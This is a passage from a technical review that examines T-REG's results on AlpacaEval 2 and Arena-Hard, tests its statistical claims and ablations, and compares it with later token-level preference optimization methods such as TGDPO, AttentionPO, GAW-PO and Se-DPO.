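| Method | AlpacaEval 2 LC, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 LC, Gemma | AlpacaEval 2 raw, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 raw, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Llama | Arena-Hard, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 51.1 | 25.3 | 38.1 | 22.3 | 40.8 |
| DPO | 47.0 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 66.9 | 35.9 | 58.6 |
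| DPO-REG | 50.8 | 70.3 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 40.3 | 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 73.5 | 47.1 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 63.0 |
| SimPO-REG | 53.8 | 74.5 | 48.8 | 70.5 | 34.4 | 64.2 |
| RTO | 49.2 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 68.7 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| SePO | 48.5 | – | 45.5 | – | 33.1 | – |
| TDPO₁ | 45.4 | 66.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 29.1 | 46.7 |
| TDPO₂ | 43.2 | 64.3 | 40.2 | 59.3 | 34.0 | 55.7 |

T-REG produced its largest gains when added to DPO on Llama, with increases of 3.8 points on the length-controlled win rate, 5.1 on the raw win rate and 4.4 on Arena-Hard. The "up to" figures in the abstract, 3.8 and 4.4, both come from this one trained model. In the other three combinations of model and base method, T-REG added between 1.0 and 1.6 points on the length-controlled win rate and on Arena-Hard.

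Zhou and colleagues write that T-REG "consistently outperforms" the baselines. Each T-REG model did beat its own base method on the length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard. On Gemma, however, adding T-REG slightly lowered the raw win rate, from 66.9% to 66.4% with DPO and from 70.7% to 70.5% with SimPO. RTO, which runs reinforcement learning on token rewards from a DPO model, also beat DPO-REG on Gemma by 2.9 points on Arena-Hard and 2.3 points on the raw win rate. Plain SimPO beat DPO-REG on all three Gemma measures, so switching from DPO to SimPO helped that model more than adding token rewards to DPO.

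A change in answer length may explain the mixed Gemma results. The length-controlled score exceeded the raw one by 2.0 points for DPO and by 3.9 for DPO-REG, which suggests that T-REG made Gemma's answers somewhat shorter, as its revision prompts encourage. On Llama, the length-controlled score was 1.0 point above the raw one for DPO but 0.3 below it for DPO-REG. DPO-REG's answers there were probably longer than DPO's, so some of the 4.4-point gain on Arena-Hard could come from length. Zhou and colleagues report no answer lengths that could confirm these changes.

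The rival token-level methods did less well than in their own papers. Both TDPO variants, which constrain drift at each token, scored below DPO on every measure. SePO, which trains only on selected tokens, beat DPO only on the length-controlled measure for Llama. On Gemma, it produced degenerate text despite extensive tuning, so Zhou and colleagues give no scores. RTO was the strongest of the three and beat DPO on five of the six measures. These results come from a competing team's training runs, with settings from ranges recommended for other models, and may understate what the methods can do.

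Zhou and colleagues state that T-REG improves on the starting model by up to 20.0 points on Arena-Hard, but the gains in the table are 18.0 points for DPO-REG on Llama, 19.4 for DPO-REG on Gemma, and 23.4 for SimPO-REG on Gemma. Their figure for AlpacaEval 2, 24.8 points, matches the table for DPO-REG on Llama, but DPO alone accounts for 21.0 of those points. In the abstract of the ACL version, they repeat the gains of 3.8 and 4.4 points over DPO and keep the word "consistently".

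Zhou and colleagues also added T-REG to WPO, an earlier method from an overlapping team that suits preference data the policy did not write itself. They trained on pairs selected from five Gemma answers and one by GPT-4 Turbo. Adding T-REG raised the length-controlled win rate from 76.7% to 78.0%, the highest in the paper. Both models trained on the same data, so the comparison between them is fair. The 78.0% is harder to compare with the scores in the table, because the training data included answers by GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval 2 uses as both baseline and judge.

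### How certain the gains are

Zhou and colleagues mark gains as statistically significant at the 5% level. These include all of SimPO-REG's gains on AlpacaEval 2, DPO-REG's gains in raw win rate with Llama and length-controlled win rate with Gemma, and SimPO-REG's gain with Gemma on Arena-Hard, from 63.0 to 64.2. They do not name the test. If each of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts counted as one win or loss, a gain of 1.2 points would be a net gain of six prompts. An ordinary paired test would find this significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than ten prompts.

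That is implausibly few. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran the same GPT-4.1 judge setup on fixed answers to Arena-Hard 2.0, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, or roughly a hundred. The total score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled. T-REG's experiments used the older version of Arena-Hard and a different judge, so the rate may differ. Still, the significance marks probably refer to something narrower than a fresh sample of prompts, such as the variation between repeated evaluations of one trained model. By the same arithmetic, the 4.4-point gain on Llama is a net 22 prompts. It would be significant if the models' results differed on no more than about a quarter of the prompts, which is conceivable.

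Zhou and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but published DPO scores give some idea of how much results vary between runs. For the same Llama model and ArmoRM-labelled data, Zhou and colleagues got DPO scores of 47.0% length-controlled and 46.0% raw, while *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) quotes the SimPO paper's DPO results as 48.2% and 47.5%. These differences of 1.2 and 1.5 points are about as large as T-REG's gains outside its best case. Against the SimPO paper's scores, DPO-REG's lead shrinks from 3.8 to 2.6 points length-controlled and from 5.1 to 3.6 points raw.

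The search over $\alpha$ could also have inflated T-REG's scores. Zhou and colleagues tried three values and do not say what data they used to choose among them. Suppose they kept the value with the best benchmark score, T-REG had no real effect, and all runs varied equally by chance. The best of three T-REG runs would then beat a single run of the base method 75% of the time, and would win in all four combinations of model and base method about 32% of the time. With $\alpha$ fixed in advance, T-REG would win in all four 6% of the time.

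T-REG probably improves DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, since the gains there are well above the differences between published DPO runs. For the other three combinations, the results are consistent with either a small gain or none. The experiments used only two models of similar size, so they don't show how T-REG affects larger ones. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences also can't show whether the answers became more accurate or whether people would notice the difference.

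### Which parts of the method matter

Zhou and colleagues ran three variants of DPO-REG on Llama.

| Variant | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 LC | AlpacaEval 2 raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| DPO-REG | 40.3 | 50.8 | 51.1 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on the whole chosen answer | 32.7 | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| DPO-REG without the sequence weight | 35.1 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO-REG with token rewards from a DPO model | 36.9 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

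Fine-tuning on the whole chosen answer raises the probability of all its tokens equally. This common addition to DPO can prevent degenerate text, but it lowered every score in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even chosen answers contain weak tokens, which this loss reinforces and T-REG does not. But the variant also leaves out the rejected answer and, in the published formula, the sequence weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of tokens. The formula also lacks a minus sign, presumably a misprint, and taken literally would make chosen answers less probable.

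Removing the sequence weight eliminated most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and put the model slightly below DPO on Arena-Hard. Part of this drop may be due to stronger regularization, because removing the weight at the same $\alpha$ doubles the regularizer at the start of training. A smaller $\alpha$ might have compensated, but Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they searched for one.

When the token rewards came from a DPO model instead of being self-generated, the regularizer's gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 3.8 points to 2.8, and its gain in raw win rate fell only slightly. On Arena-Hard, its gain fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. The self-generated rewards thus had a clear advantage only on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are harder, though they also take less compute.

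Zhou and colleagues do not report a more direct control, which would shuffle the self-generated rewards among the tokens of each answer. Shuffling would keep the rewards' total and spread but remove the information about which token each reward belonged to. If the gains remained, they would have to come from the overall weight on each answer, not from credit assignment.

### Evidence on the token rewards themselves

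Zhou and colleagues examined credit assignment directly in only three examples, all from Chatbot Arena, comparing the implicit token rewards of a Llama model trained with DPO to those of one trained with DPO-REG. In the first, the user wanted only the initial letter of "Test" capitalized, but the answer capitalized the whole word. DPO gave this a positive reward and DPO-REG a negative one. In the second, the correct answer was one dog, and again only DPO-REG gave the wrong answer a negative reward. In the third, the answer 4 was correct, and only DPO-REG rewarded it.

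All three examples favor T-REG, but Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they chose them, and three are too few to establish an error rate. The examples also show the rewards the policy learned, not the self-generated rewards that guided its training, so the two revision prompts' accuracy at identifying good and bad tokens remains unmeasured.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative results on token-level credit and say they know of no benchmark for it. However, they could have run a simple test by extending the work of Rafailov and colleagues, who had already checked DPO's rewards on a summary with planted errors. Repeating this check on a few hundred answers and counting how often the planted errors received the lowest rewards would have given error rates for both the revision prompts and the trained policies.

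## How T-REG compares with later token-level methods

Researchers proposed more token-level variants of DPO in 2025 and 2026. They differ from T-REG in where the token signal comes from, where it enters the loss, and whether it changes as the policy learns. The papers on five of these variants (TGDPO, AttentionPO, GAW-PO, TBPO and Se-DPO) do not include T-REG as a baseline, so these methods can only be compared with it indirectly.

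### Where the token signal comes from

T-REG gets its token-level rewards from a frozen model given two revision prompts. TGDPO, from June 2025, instead requires a model already trained with DPO and scores each token by that model's implicit reward, as RTO does.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduces AttentionPO, which weights tokens using attention, a measure of how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The reference model is shown both answers and asked to name the better one with a single letter. AttentionPO records the attention from that letter's position to each token, averages it over both orders of the answers, and scales the weights to sum to 1 within each answer. This takes two forward passes per pair, compared with four for T-REG.

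In AttentionPO's Llama data, the tokens with the most weight include "Yes", "No", "False" and the first part of "doesn't", which could plausibly affect a judge's verdict. But attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a token counted for or against an answer. In the boiling-water example, a judge might attend closely to the correct explanation of air pressure because it is the rejected answer's main strength. AttentionPO would then lower the probability of that explanation more strongly than DPO does, which is the opposite of T-REG's aim.

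Two methods that Huang and colleagues tested for comparison also weight tokens without an extra model. OTPO bases its weights on distances between the model's internal representations of tokens. TI-DPO, from *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, combines a bell-shaped prior over positions with the size of a gradient that measures how strongly the output depends on each token.

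GAW-PO has a signed signal and addresses the problem of good text in rejected answers directly. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compute the parameter change that would make each rejected token more probable. They take its inner product with the change that would favor the chosen answer, and with the average such change over the whole dataset. If the larger of the two products, $s_t$, is positive, pushing the token down would also work against chosen answers. The token's weight is

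$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right),$$

which lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore weakens the push on every rejected token and leaves the chosen answer alone. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, so it is relatively more expensive than T-REG's scoring.

TBPO, the method in *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), compares the chosen and rejected answers position by position until the shorter one ends. At each position, it treats the chosen answer's token as the preferred one, with a correction for the difference in the preceding text. It has no separate signal for good and bad tokens, so it treats the tokens of a correct explanation in a rejected answer as less preferred at every position compared.

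*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, August 2026) computes its signal from the policy during training. A small network takes the absolute value of each token's current implicit reward and the reference model's entropy at that position, and outputs a weight for the token. Entropy is included as a measure of uncertainty because log-ratios fluctuate more where the reference model is unsure. The weights in each answer average 1.

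| Method | Source of the token signal | Where it enters the loss | Does it change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REG | Reference model under two revision prompts | Term added to DPO | No |
| TGDPO | Implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model | Weights inside the sigmoid | No |
| AttentionPO | Reference model's attention while judging the pair | Weights inside the sigmoid | No |
| GAW-PO | Gradient overlap with chosen answers | Weights inside the sigmoid, rejected answer only | No |
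| TBPO | The pair's label, applied at each position | A separate comparison per position | Yes, through the policy's probabilities |
| Se-DPO | Policy's implicit rewards and reference entropy | Weights inside the sigmoid | Yes |

### Weights inside the sigmoid

Four of these methods multiply each implicit token reward $\hat r_t$ by a weight $c_t$ before DPO compares the totals:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t c_{w,t}\, \hat r_{w,t} - \sum_t c_{l,t}\, \hat r_{l,t}\Big).$$

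TGDPO sets $c_{w,t} = 1 + \alpha r_t$ and $c_{l,t} = 1 - \alpha r_t$, where $r_t$ is the DPO-trained model's reward. T-REG's gradient contains the same factors, but its sequence weight still depends on the unweighted totals. This difference hardly matters when the token weights are close to 1, but it matters a great deal for AttentionPO. In AttentionPO's Llama-3-8B-Instruct data, chosen answers average 357 tokens and the heaviest token holds about 9% of the weight, roughly 33 times its share under DPO. Suppose that token's log-ratio is −1 and the others add up to +10. DPO's total for the answer is +9. If the remaining weight is spread evenly, AttentionPO's total is about −24, as if the policy had moved away from the answer.

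Token weights also disturb the cancellation of normalizing terms that DPO relies on. When the penalty for diverging from the reference model varies by token, each position has its own normalizing term, and these terms differ between the two answers because the preceding text differs. *TGDPO* drops them on the grounds that, for a given pair, they only add a constant inside the sigmoid and don't move its maximum. This holds for a single pair, but across many pairs the constants change the sequence weights and so the balance between pairs. Zhao and colleagues call their own version an approximation for this reason. T-REG keeps the DPO term intact, though its added term has no comparable derivation.

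Zhao and colleagues describe a large weight as a weaker penalty on drift, which lets the policy move further on important tokens, while Huang and colleagues describe it as a stronger penalty. The math supports the stronger penalty. If drift at position $t$ is penalized with coefficient $\beta_t$, the token's reward is $\beta_t$ times its log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every possible token there. The weight relative to DPO should then be $\beta_t/\beta$, but the Se-DPO paper defines it as $\beta/\beta_t$. This part of the algorithm's justification therefore fails, though the algorithm can still work because a larger weight gives a harder push at each step.

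On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM-labelled pairs, TGDPO raised DPO's Arena-Hard score by 4.3 points, from 36.2 to 40.5, and its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.7 points, from 40.8 to 42.5. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of signal, DPO-derived rewards, in T-REG on the same model and gained 1.0 point on Arena-Hard and 5.0 on the raw win rate. The two experiments differ in judge and training settings as well as in where the rewards enter the loss, so they do not show that putting the weights inside the sigmoid works better.

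TGDPO's published settings also make it hard to attribute its gains to token credit. Its token rewards use a $\beta$ of 0.01, so a token that DPO made 100 times more probable has a reward of only 0.046. This reward would change the token's weight by less than 1% in the ArmoRM run, where $\alpha$ was 0.2, and by 2.3% on pairs labelled by another reward model, PairRM, where $\alpha$ was 0.5. On the PairRM pairs, TGDPO scored 43.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.3 on Arena-Hard, while plain DPO with the same main $\beta$ of 0.1 scored 34.8 and 26.7. Such small changes in weight seem unlikely to produce this difference, unless the code scales the rewards differently from the equations.

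Replacing the token rewards with those of a weaker DPO model barely changed the scores, which were 42.8 and 34.3. *TGDPO* presents this as robustness to reward quality. The result could equally mean that the improvement depends little on which tokens receive credit.

### Whether prompts put credit in the right place

AttentionPO compares a prompt-based signal with several token-level methods. The table gives its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and its Arena-Hard scores, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The Instruct model was trained on its own answers, which PairRM labelled. The SFT model, a Llama-3-8B that had only supervised fine-tuning before this training, was trained on answers by other models.

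| Method | AlpacaEval 2 LC, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 LC, SFT | Arena-Hard, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.6 | 37.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| DPO | 49.0 | 54.0 | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| TDPO | 37.7 | 41.0 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| TI-DPO | 35.4 | 38.7 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| OTPO | 51.3 | 52.6 | 24.2 | 46.3 |
| AttentionPO | 60.8 | 52.1 | 21.6 | 49.7 |
| AttentionPO with stated weights | 58.0 | 61.4 | – | – |

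With the Instruct model, AttentionPO beat DPO by 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but scored slightly below it on Arena-Hard. With the SFT model, it beat DPO by 11.2 points on Arena-Hard but scored slightly below it on AlpacaEval 2. TI-DPO barely changed either model's scores, which suggests a problem with its settings more than with its signal. Huang and colleagues took tuned settings from the SimPO paper for most baselines, but not for TDPO, TI-DPO or OTPO.

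In the variant with stated weights, the model wrote out importance scores from 1 to 5. It could not reliably list every token, so it divided the answer into parts and scored those instead. Even then, only 10,111 of about 60,000 training pairs passed the check that the scores matched the text. The resulting model had the best Arena-Hard score in the table, but it trained for five epochs instead of one, on pairs that the model could reproduce well, and no DPO run used the same subset. The result is encouraging for prompting a model to assign credit to phrases, but some of the gain may come from the selection of pairs.

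The later method most similar to T-REG's contrast is GCPO, a reinforcement learning method that Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer's reward compares with the group's. GCPO varies this credit by token. For reasoning about images, Li and colleagues run the current policy on each sampled answer twice, once with the original question and once with an added instruction to answer wrongly. The KL divergence between the two next-token distributions measures how much the instruction matters at each position. They rank the positions within an answer by this divergence and convert the ranks to weights from 0 to 1. They report consistent gains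 over GRPO and its variant DAPO in both multimodal reasoning and image generation.

They argue that the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two prompts reflects the odds that the answer is correct, which resembles the coin-toss reading of T-REG's reward. But a KL divergence is never negative and covers all possible next tokens, so it locates sensitive positions without showing whether the token actually written was good. The sign comes from the reward for the whole answer, so a correct step in a failed answer could receive a heavy penalty.

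Prompt contrasts also showed two weaknesses during GCPO's development. The first token of an answer often had a large divergence regardless of its importance, and the wording of the negative prompt affected results. Explicitly asking for a wrong answer worked better than a generic instruction to answer the question. T-REG's revision prompts could have similar weaknesses, although its bounded rewards limit the effect of an extreme first-token score.

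Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, used token rewards from language models to write statements that a group can accept. Each person's reward for a token is its log-probability under a model that represents that person, for example one prompted with the person's opinion. Searching for the statement with the highest total reward for the least satisfied person improved worst-case agreement over their baselines. This supports adding up such rewards over a statement, but it is little evidence about the rewards for individual tokens, because the reward doesn't subtract the log-probability under an opposing prompt, and a predictable word can score well for everyone.

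### The stale-credit objection

Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed token credit becomes outdated as the policy learns, and they count T-REG among the methods with this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 pairs and tracked the implicit token rewards. Of the tokens in the top fifth by absolute reward early in training, only 56% were also in the top fifth at the end. In a separate run of Se-DPO, the overlap between the most heavily weighted tokens was 33.6%. Choosing tokens at random would give an overlap of 20%.

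The main test is a comparison with Static-Credit, a baseline that computes token weights once, after a warm-up of about 4% of training, and then freezes them. The test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM data, and its results include scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
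| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Static-Credit | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Longer answers explain little of the AlpacaEval 2 gain, since Se-DPO also led DPO by 47.4% to 38.2% after length correction. Its MT-Bench score is more worrying, because it fell a full point below the starting model's. With PairRM data, Se-DPO scored 7.4 overall, with scores above 9 for writing and the humanities but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. There is no matching breakdown for DPO, so the size of any loss in those categories is unknown.

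Another ablation makes it less clear that live updates cause Se-DPO's gain over DPO. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Se-DPO scored 28.8 on Arena-Hard with the usual 4% warm-up, 22.8 with 20% and 25.2 with 50%, while DPO scored 23.2. If they did, the gain should shrink gradually as the warm-up gets longer, but the 20% setting scored lower than both the 50% setting and DPO.

Static-Credit's weak result does not show that T-REG, which Zhao and colleagues cite but did not run, would also do poorly. Static-Credit freezes implicit rewards, which are created by training. They are all zero at the first step and still mostly noise after 4% of training, so a large change in their ranking is expected even if the right credit never changes. T-REG's rewards come from knowledge that the reference model already has. For example, the claim that water boils at 90 °C at sea level is wrong throughout training.

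The objection is partly right, because how much a policy still has to learn about a token changes during training. T-REG adjusts for this only through the sequence weight, which applies to the whole pair. If the policy has already stopped favoring an error but still ranks the pair wrongly for other reasons, T-REG keeps pushing the policy away from the error at full strength. Periodically rescoring the answers with the current policy would show whether this hurts performance.

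GAW-PO gives direct evidence that fixed token-level credit can help. Dutulescu and colleagues computed its weights once, before training, and the method averaged 41.99% over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, compared with 41.02% for DPO. Random weights with the same mean did worse than the gradient-based ones, so the benefit did not come only from penalizing rejected answers less. With weak regularization ($\beta$ = 0.002), GAW-PO still reached 47.8%, while DPO lost almost all of its performance.

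### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

Several of these papers start from the same public model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but report different scores for it before any preference training. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are raw win rates.

| Experiment | Preference labels | Judge | AlpacaEval 2, start | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | Arena-Hard, start | Arena-Hard, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
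| T-REG | ArmoRM | GPT-4 Turbo | 25.3 | 46.0 | 22.3 | 35.9 |
| TGDPO | ArmoRM | GPT-4o | 30.6 | 40.8 | 21.4 | 36.2 |
| TGDPO | PairRM | GPT-4o | 30.6 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 30.4 |
| AttentionPO | PairRM | GPT-4o mini | 32.6 | 44.7 | 37.6 | 54.0 |

Before preference optimization, the same model's Arena-Hard score ranges from 21.4 to 37.6 across these papers. This difference must come from the judge and the way the experimenters generated and graded the answers. At 16.2 points, it is larger than any gain over DPO that the papers report on Arena-Hard for this model, so AttentionPO's score of 52.1 is not evidence that it beats DPO-REG, which scored 40.3.

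Comparing gains over DPO instead of absolute scores helps only partly, because the DPO baselines differ in strength and a method has more room to improve on a weaker one. DPO added 20.7 points to the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate in the T-REG experiments but 10.2 in the TGDPO experiments with the same kind of labels. The Se-DPO paper reports the same scores for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO as the TGDPO paper, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues copied them. They do not name the judge they used for their own runs, so comparing Se-DPO with Static-Credit, which they ran themselves, is safer than comparing it with DPO.

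Even the ranking of methods changes between papers. TDPO scored well below DPO in the T-REG and AttentionPO experiments. The two scored about the same in the TGDPO experiments, where TDPO's drift penalty was scaled by only 0.01 and so barely changed the DPO loss. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B, TDPO averaged 67.9% over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 66.2% for DPO and 70.5% for the better version of TBPO.

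Dutulescu and colleagues compared methods more uniformly, using one starting checkpoint, one set of preference pairs and mostly tasks with checkable answers. The differences were much smaller than on the judged benchmarks. The three earlier token-weighting methods they tested, including TIS-DPO and TI-DPO, scored between 0.5 points below DPO and 0.3 points above it.
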